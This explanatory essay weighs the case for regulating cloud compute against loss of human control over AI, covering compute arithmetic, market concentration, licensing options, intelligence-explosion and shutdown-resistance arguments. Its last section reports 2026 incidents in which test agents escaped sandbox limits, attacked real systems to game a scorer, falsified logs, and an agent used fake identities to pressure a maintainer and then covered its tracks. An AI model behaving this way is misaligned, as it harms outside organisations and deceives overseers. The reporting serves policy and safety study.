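# Whether Cloud Computing and AI Development Should Be Regulated and Monitored to Prevent Loss of Human Control

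## What does cloud computing have to do with control over AI?

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. A customer who needs a thousand machines for an afternoon pays for the afternoon, and the provider buys, houses and cools the machines and replaces them when they fail. Amazon began the modern version of this business in 2006 with Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, by the technology-policy researcher Ramzanali, describes the data centres where the computing happens. They are warehouses of servers connected by copper and fibre-optic cables, and they use millions of gallons of water a day and hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

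Companies that develop artificial intelligence are now among the biggest tenants of cloud data centres. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, need so much computing power that only a handful of organisations can build one. Some people fear that unregulated AI development will produce systems that exceed human intelligence and escape human control, and they want governments to watch, license or limit large-scale computing. Others think the fear is premature, consider computing power a poor sign of danger, or object that such controls would sacrifice too much privacy and concentrate too much power. Both sides discuss the cloud because a government could oversee computing facilities more easily than ideas and code, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a mid-sized city is difficult to duplicate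 or hide.

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by loss of control. The term describes a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. This could happen suddenly, or gradually as institutions hand over more decisions than they can check. Superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. People often confuse the two, but a system well short of superintelligence might copy itself onto machines that nobody thinks to search, and a superintelligence might, at least in principle, continue to accept correction. Neither term covers misuse, such as a criminal using an AI system to break into a bank. Some of the same rules apply to misuse, but in that case the system is doing what a person told it to do.

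### Chips, training and inference

An ordinary processor works through a few complicated tasks very quickly. An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what a modern AI model requires. Many accelerators are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the design began in computer graphics. In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to build or run a system. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

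A model is a very long list of numbers, which are set during training. In the main stage of training, the computer has the model predict each next word in a batch of text, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with new batches, through trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks well. Running the finished model to give answers or take actions is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular product gives a great many answers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, puts OpenAI's audience at around a billion people and estimates that in 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Even within research and development, most of the compute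 in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that covers only the final training run therefore covers a small part of the compute used.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once. The numbers that make up the model and the intermediate results that training must keep don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread the model over many chips. To save time, they also give different groups of chips different slices of the data. After each step, the groups must combine their corrections before any of them can continue, so a slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and wire them with special high-speed links. Inference requires fewer connected chips, since a single copy of a model may need only one server or a few.

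The result is a small number of very large sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators. That number was modest by 2026, when Colossus 1, a site in Memphis, had roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

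### The arithmetic of a training run

Anyone who knows the hardware and the length of the job can estimate the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because no chip runs at full speed the whole time. Chips sometimes have to wait for data from memory, for other chips, or for an engineer to replace a failed part.

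Some laws set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so at 40% use it delivers about 4 × 10^14. A developer with 25,000 H100s would get 10^19 FLOP per second and reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. One H100 would need about 7,900 years.

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. The same run takes about 579 days with 5,000 chips and about 13 days with the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, assuming all of them are equivalent to H100s. A legal limit on total FLOP would cover all of these runs, whereas a limit on the number of chips in one place would miss a developer who stayed under it by training for longer.

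The formula doesn't depend on the model's design, training data or purpose. This matters for regulation because a cloud company already knows most of the terms. It has to know which chips a customer rented and for how long in order to bill them. The share of the chips' peak performance that the customer used is less certain, but the company can assume 100% to calculate an upper limit. For example, 25,000 H100s running for 116 days cannot have done more than about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably measure how much compute a job used, and tell broadly what kind of job it was, without reading the customer's code or data.

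### Who holds the computing power?

The most commonly cited figures are shares of cloud revenue. Ramzanali, writing for winter 2026, gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, a total of 62% that he rounds up to two-thirds of the market. These match the third-quarter 2025 figures in *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) by Synergy Research Group, whose estimates most of the trade press follows. A year later the order was the same, but the gaps had narrowed. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, in a market worth $167.7 billion for the quarter. Some of the share that Amazon and Microsoft lost went to newcomers. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026 and began selling cloud services the same year, had about 3%.

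But revenue is a rough guide to power over AI. AI services make up only about a third of that market, and much of the rest is websites, databases and company software. Revenue also leaves out the chips that a company keeps for itself. The number of chips is a better guide, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. One of the newer TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, is equal to about 2.3 H100s by this measure.

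By that measure, ownership is more concentrated than the revenue shares suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held around a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it is too low by an unknown amount, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap.

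The companies that own the chips are often different from the ones that build the models.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate by Epoch AI) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents nearly all of it, from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Draws on the chips of its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents nearly all of it, from Google, Amazon and others |
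| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Draws on the chips of its parent, Meta, which also rents |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Draws on the chips of its parent, SpaceX, which also rents some out |

These estimates have wide margins of error. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its machines between DeepMind and paying customers.

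Anthropic's contracts indicate how much a developer without its own data centres depends on companies that have them. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) lists commitments of $121.3 billion with Google, $120.5 billion with SpaceX, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, taken from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the same prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. A cloud company with such ties may not be a neutral party between a developer and the state.

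The distinction between renting and owning data centres is also becoming less clear. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own but could not borrow on good enough terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, so it settled for controlling the design of a Texas site that another company builds and owns. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI leased the campus in August 2026. The company's entire fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic takes leases worth $125.2 billion in rent. Three companies share a site in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe, the developer, owns the campus, Oracle fills it with servers, and OpenAI trains and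 runs its models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Oracle e OpenAI encerram planos de expansão de principal data center*.

Heim and colleagues avoid having to decide which of the three is the "cloud company" with a duty to keep records. They use the term "compute providers" and include firms that supply computing power to themselves, since a developer could otherwise avoid a rule by calling its use internal. Such a firm is probably harder to check than one that rents computing power to others, and this is one of the known gaps in monitoring.

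A further difficulty with governing AI through its hardware is that a rule covering every large data centre would reach a great deal of computing that has no connection with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* offers a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. With the median estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory added, the five had a little under 40% of the total, so most of the world's AI chips were being used for something else.

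### Four kinds of measure

Governments often make private companies help enforce the law. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which keep records and act against money laundering. They propose that compute providers do the same for AI. Proposals for "regulating the cloud" vary widely, but they can be arranged by how much force each one uses.

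1. Recording and reporting. Companies keep records of large data centres and large computing jobs, and pass certain facts to a public authority. Nobody has to ask permission for anything.
2. Identifying customers. Providers verify who is renting large amounts of compute and who stands behind them, a duty that banking calls know-your-customer, or KYC. Ramzanali supports this too, mainly to stop hackers and unauthorised AI training, and he believes it would not get in the way of legitimate users.
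3. Licensing. A developer needs official permission before it trains or runs a model above some size. The authority can attach conditions or refuse, and providers turn away customers who have no licence.
4. Capping or halting. The law sets an upper limit on the compute that anyone may use to train or run an AI system, or stops a whole class of work outright. Under a licence a developer can satisfy the authority and proceed; under a cap, good conduct does not raise the limit.

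An order to switch off a single system would be narrower than the fourth measure and could accompany any of the four. Heim and colleagues list it among the powers a provider might use, for instance against software that spreads itself like a computer worm. The order would have to be precise to avoid disrupting other services. When AWS had what Ramzanali calls a minor outage in October 2025, WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit went down and some people could not reach their bank accounts.

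Arguments about one of these measures do not automatically apply to the others. Showing that a cap would hold back medical research gives no reason to oppose a register of large data centres. But the stronger measures depend on the weaker ones, because an authority cannot enforce a licence without knowing who the customer is, or a cap without counting compute. Someone who objects to record keeping itself, for example on privacy grounds, therefore has an objection to all four measures, while someone who objects only to halting can consistently support the other three.

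## Why might unregulated AI development end in a loss of human control?

The case for overseeing large-scale computing starts from the prediction that, without rules, developers will eventually build AI systems that people cannot correct or switch off. Most writers who make this prediction rely on some version of the following argument.

1. AI systems keep getting more capable as developers use more compute and better methods.
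2. They come to exceed people at most cognitive work, including the research that produces better AI.
3. Nobody knows how to give such systems exactly the goals that people intend, and a capable system with different goals has a reason to resist correction.
4. Companies and countries compete, so no developer can afford to stop, or to keep people in charge of decisions that machines make faster.
5. Therefore, without rules that bind all the competitors, people lose control.

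The argument depends most on the premise about competition. Without competitive pressure, developers could wait until they knew how to build a system that accepts correction, and the other premises would describe a research problem. Competition is also the condition that a law could most directly change. The premise about resistance is probably the most disputed, but one version of the argument works without it.

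### From Turing to Bostrom

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (Aguirre, 2024, *Close the Gates*). His reasons were that machines do not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He sounded less certain in another remark that year, when he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", although the species would still feel humbled (Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Anyone who predicts a loss of control therefore has to explain why nobody would turn off the power, or why doing so would fail.

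I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also expected the step from human ability to ultraintelligence to be short, and guessed that it would only double the cost.

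Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought its value to the world would be enormous, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He spent only a few lines on that condition, in a paper mostly about language, memory and recall.

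The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), to the condition. He often leaves his conclusion implicit, as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* points out, so critics have had to reconstruct the argument. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates it as a series of propositions. In this version, an AI project gains the ability to modify itself, and it does so because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so its intelligence grows explosively. It then holds a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world, and its goals are unlikely to match ours. This argument requires one system to get far ahead of all others. The arguments of Aguirre and other later writers don't, so evidence that several systems will stay level with each other would count against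 Bostrom's argument but not theirs.

### How far can more compute take AI?

Aguirre supports the first premise with the record of the previous decade, when the compute used in the largest training run grew about 100-million-fold, to around 10^25 FLOP. More training compute reliably improved the scores that developers train for, such as accuracy in predicting the next word. Broader abilities track compute less closely. Aguirre admits that it is hard to predict which new abilities a larger model will have, though he is nearly certain that it will have some.

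Aguirre also listed fifteen human abilities that AI systems lacked or were weak in, and gave his odds on how AI would reach a high human level in each. For planning, he put 30% on simply scaling up existing systems, 65% on combining them with other known techniques, and 5% on new inventions. Sentience was the only ability for which he thought new inventions would probably be necessary, and he doubts that a machine needs sentience to do AI research. These are one person's guesses, and he has underestimated the technology before. An earlier version of his essay said that no AI system could reason formally and reliably through many steps, and he withdrew the sentence after OpenAI released its o1-preview model.

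This premise would be false if AI reached a lasting plateau, with models no longer getting better at anything important even as developers kept multiplying their compute and improving their methods. Slower progress would only cause a delay, and people who think the fear is premature are mostly arguing about timing.

The second premise could fail even if the first is true. AI research might depend on something that stays scarce, such as good judgement about which problems matter, or chips for running experiments. Experiments already took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and an AI system that came up with many more of them would still need chips to run them.

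### How fast could a system improve itself?

Bostrom describes self-improvement with a simple equation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives it in words: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is its resistance to improvement. In symbols:

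dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, t is time, O is effort and R is resistance. At the beginning, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it supplies some too. Benthall follows Bostrom in writing the total as O = aI + b, where b is the effort from outside and aI is the system's own contribution, which grows in proportion to its intelligence. If resistance stays at a constant value k, the equation becomes:

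dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

The solution grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. Once the system does most of the work itself, its intelligence doubles about every 0.69 × k/a units of time.

Benthall objects that resistance may rise as well. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes a longer search. If resistance rises linearly with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. The rate of improvement then settles at a constant a/c, so intelligence still increases, but only linearly.

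A numerical example shows how much depends on this. Let intelligence start at 1, let effort equal intelligence, and measure time in years.

| How resistance behaves | Intelligence after 5 years | Intelligence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | No finite value after year 1 | No finite value after year 1 |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence (R = √I) | 12 | 36 |
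| Rises in step with intelligence (R = I) | 6 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence (R = I²) | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance, as Benthall notes, so the equation can show which assumptions lead to an explosion but cannot predict its date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom as saying that the equations are "intended for illustration only". In one of his examples, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that resistance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Benthall is therefore slightly unfair when he writes that Bostrom never mentions rising resistance.

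Bostrom calls a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. One commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* found the case for the faster speeds weak. A new human-level system might improve suddenly by reading the whole internet or by moving to far more chips, but its developers would probably have used up those gains before reaching human level. The commenter was probably right, since developers now train models on trillions of words, and Anthropic has signed single compute contracts worth more than $100 billion. A transition over months or years is harder to rule out, and a legislature might still be unable to respond in time.

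Benthall also tries to show where resistance would come from. He takes prediction as a central part of intelligence and asks how a system could get better at it:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but without new data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
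- It could gather better data, which means interacting with the world outside.

A system can therefore improve only up to a limit by changing its own code, and after that it needs more hardware and more data. Benthall rejects the doomsday scenario outright in his abstract, but in the body of the paper he more accurately calls his case "not a decisive argument". We can't infer from a limit on accuracy how far below it today's systems are. A large company may also simply buy more hardware for a system it uses.

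His argument against an intelligence explosion is also, unusually for a sceptic, a reason to pay attention to data centres. If hardware and data set the limits, he writes, then regulators who control "generic computing hardware and data storage" may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It describes a scenario in which an AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and 10,000 copies of it run at once. Together they would do roughly the work of a million human researchers, if the copies don't duplicate each other's work. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, according to the paper, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

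Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's generation needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second to process text at human speed. A million AI researchers running at that speed would need 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per second, or 2.5 million to 25 million H100s running at 40% of their peak. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the world had about 16 million. More efficient models would need fewer chips, and a tenfold speed-up might not take a million researchers. But on these figures, the research workforce in the scenario would need too many chips to run in a small, hidden facility.

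### Why would a machine resist correction?

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its online shop running as cheaply as possible. The agent cannot do that if someone switches it off, so a plan in which it stays on achieves the goal better, even though the agent has no fear of death and nobody mentioned survival. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. His list of such aims includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring resources.

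An AI agent with a reason to resist shutdown will do so only if it foresees the shutdown, has some means of preventing it, and gives more weight to its goal than to an instruction to stop. Developers can train systems to stop when told. The premise that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown would fail if such training worked reliably on systems more capable than their trainers, or if those systems did not pursue goals beyond the task at hand.

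Aguirre argues that an AI system can know what people value without caring about it. This is a reply to the common objection that an intelligent system would know better. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review of such objections, quotes a critic who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to values such as not killing people. But some human psychopaths know what others consider wrong, and can behave accordingly when it suits them. Training rewards a system for what it says and does, so the training process cannot easily distinguish a system that cares from one that acts as if it did. Aguirre believes that nobody currently has a method, even in theory, for making an advanced system care reliably, though a discovery could change that.

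Aguirre also thinks people would lose control even if the alignment problem were solved. People sometimes give harmful orders, so a system cannot be both completely obedient and completely benevolent. If it refuses an order for our own good, Aguirre says, it is not under human control. This defines control too strictly. A model that refuses to help build a bomb but lets its operators retrain it or shut it down is still under control in the sense that matters here, because people can still correct it, although it is harder to say which people have that power.

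### Sudden takeover and gradual handover

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, humans could suddenly lose control of AI in two ways. Automated research could advance faster than its safeguards, or someone could deliberately release a capable system without any. The second case begins as misuse but becomes a loss of control when the person who released the system can no longer recall it. The researchers describe an agent that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to fund its operations, much as North Korean hackers have stolen money to fund their government.

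People could also lose control without any machine rebelling. A company might let AI write emails and do routine administration, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Each step would save time or money, and competitors who refused to follow would fall behind. After some years, the staff who could do the work by hand would have left or lost the skill. People could still switch the system off, but their livelihoods would depend on it, much as a country depends on its power grid. Armies would face the same pressure to automate if their opponents did.

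This gradual version could happen through ordinary growth in capability, without an intelligence explosion or a machine with hostile goals, as long as competition keeps rewarding people who delegate to AI. It also needs a different remedy, because a limit on training runs would do little to stop a bank or an army from handing too many decisions to existing models. Rules would have to cover how organisations use AI, for example by requiring them to keep trained people and a working manual alternative.

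Aguirre thinks that even well-meaning managers could not stay in charge of a superintelligence. He compares them to a chief executive whose entire staff works 100 times faster than she does, so that she can approve their proposals without being able to understand them. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from the study of control systems that, roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the system it controls has ways to vary.

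The law proves less than Aguirre suggests, because a controller must be complex to steer every action of a complex system, but not to stop it. An on/off switch is enough for that. Shareholders can likewise dismiss a company's board even if they couldn't run the company themselves. A switch is no help, however, if the system can prevent people from using it, as in a sudden takeover, or if using it would do more harm than anyone could bear, as in a gradual one.

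*Examining Popular Arguments* also discusses what it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, the reply that people will have opportunities to step in before a disaster. An intelligence explosion lasting days would leave few such opportunities, and although a gradual handover of control would leave hundreds, people would have a good commercial reason to pass up each one.

### Why wouldn't developers simply stop?

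Aguirre compares AI development to a feedback loop with nothing to damp it. Better systems attract the money and talent that produce still better ones, and they also help with the development work. In September 2024, he wrote that there was almost no regulation to slow this process. Even developers who take the danger seriously face pressure to continue, because stopping alone does little good.

Suppose five developers are each about to build a system that has a 2% chance of escaping control, independent of the others. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%. That developer has given up its business to remove less than a fifth of the danger, and it may believe that the other four are less careful than it would have been. All five might prefer that everyone stop, but none has a good reason to stop first.

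The pressure could be worse between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test. Some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

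Winning the race might not end the danger either. Aguirre imagines one developer with a perfectly loyal system and a clear lead. Rival governments would see the system as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. He expects the result to be a ruinous war, the spread of similar systems to hostile powers, or one group's domination of the rest. He concludes that competition and human control cannot stably coexist.

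Competition does not necessarily lead to a loss of control. Nuclear powers have competed for about eighty years without losing control of their weapons, though warheads can't design their successors as AI systems might. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. Competition also gives developers some reason to keep AI under control, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. But customers can only respond to failures they notice, so a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise would still sell well.

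The premise would fail if the leading developers stopped long enough to matter and their rivals waited, or if governments made an agreement and each could verify that the others were keeping it. The case for regulation depends on something like this being possible, because if competition were as irresistible as Aguirre's starkest sentences suggest, a national law would only let another country take the lead.

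### What renting adds to the danger

The four premises could lead to a loss of control whether a developer owns its chips or rents them through the cloud, but renting increases the danger in several ways, most simply by lowering the cost of entry. The training run in the previous section passes 10^26 FLOP by using 25,000 H100s for 116 days. If a chip cost $30,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent, the developer would pay $750 million to buy the chips, before the building and the power supply, or about $140 million to rent them for the run. More organisations can afford the smaller sum, and each new competitor adds to the pressure on the others.

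Renting also makes it easier to multiply a finished model. Training takes months, but the result is a file. A model of a trillion numbers stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in about 13 minutes. By Aguirre's estimate of the compute needed to match human speed, the 25,000 chips that trained a model could run between 1,000 and 10,000 copies of it as soon as training finished. An operator who wants more copies can rent more chips in another country the same afternoon. An escaped AI system could do the same with stolen money if the provider required only a working payment method. The provider could cut off such a customer, but only if it knew that something was wrong.

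The people who would suffer from a loss of control have no part in the contract between a compute provider and its customer. Neither party has to pay for the small risk to everyone else, so the price of computing doesn't include it. Economists call this an externality, like factory smoke. If a provider turns a customer away out of caution, it loses the revenue, and the customer can go to a less cautious provider. Courts sometimes make companies compensate strangers for harm, which gives companies a reason to be careful about accidents they can survive, but the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that might leave no working courts.

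## What evidence is there that AI systems can slip out of human control?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had targeted people or computers outside the test. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands and visit websites.

Arguments about these incidents often conflate three claims: that AI systems do things their operators never authorised, that they do so in the real world to people outside the test, and that people cannot regain control afterwards. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. The incidents leave little doubt about the first claim. A small number of them affected real organisations, but people did not fail to regain control in any of them.

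### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. On July 16, 2026, it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

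OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to retrieve a secret piece of text as proof that it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with one another, but its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that they got around both restrictions. They set up a shared message board and reached the internet. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and they used it as a base for later attacks. On July 11 they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

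OpenAI let three outside researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

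The researchers could reconstruct motives because these models write out their reasoning before they act. When investigators say that an agent believed something, they mean that it wrote so in this reasoning. Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents instead looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

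Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. The company had therefore unintentionally trained the model in some of the habits that led to the attack.

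The investigators found false records of what an agent had done in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents wrote that they wanted to mislead the scorer, not people. But human investigators read the same transcripts, so an agent that learns to falsify them to mislead a scorer also makes them less useful to people.

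The investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted, and left out the agents' behaviour in training since May and their later attack on OpenAI's own network. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

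### Attacks that needed no escape

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. It found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told to attack a fictional target and that their instructions ruled out internet access. The models did not break out of the test environment; the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that provided the tests.

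The three models involved behaved differently once they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and in all four it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was online. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
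- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the two models that thought they were in a simulation, at least until the evidence against it mounted. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it worked out where it was, although in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

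AISI's incident began on July 25, in a test that deliberately gave agents access to the open internet. The institute had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most each model could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan, so they were not independent of each other.

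An AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This is better evidence of deception than anything in the Hugging Face case, because the agent was trying to deceive a person. The test was partly to blame, because the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some of the instructions made the agents think that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also behaved this way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions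 were real.

### How unusual were the conditions?

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and AISI is a public body with no model to sell.

The stronger objection is that testers studied agents under conditions that customers rarely encounter. They gave agents tasks that were sometimes impossible, asked them to attack something, and removed the usual safeguards. Those safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions.

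Even so, a low rate can still mean many attacks when the number of runs is very large. If agents attacked outside systems in 1% of test runs and ordinary safeguards cut this by a factor of 100, a million runs would still produce about 100 attacks. Developers also run their most capable models internally before release, and OpenAI had not extended its customer safeguards to all of that internal work, so these unusual conditions were routine inside the organisations most likely to have a dangerous system.

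A later case suggests that an impossible task and a demand for persistence can lead agents to misbehave even outside a hacking exercise. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address that Epoch AI had prepared and 487 messages to its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. This account is second-hand, from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language article based on reporting by BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not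 confirm that.

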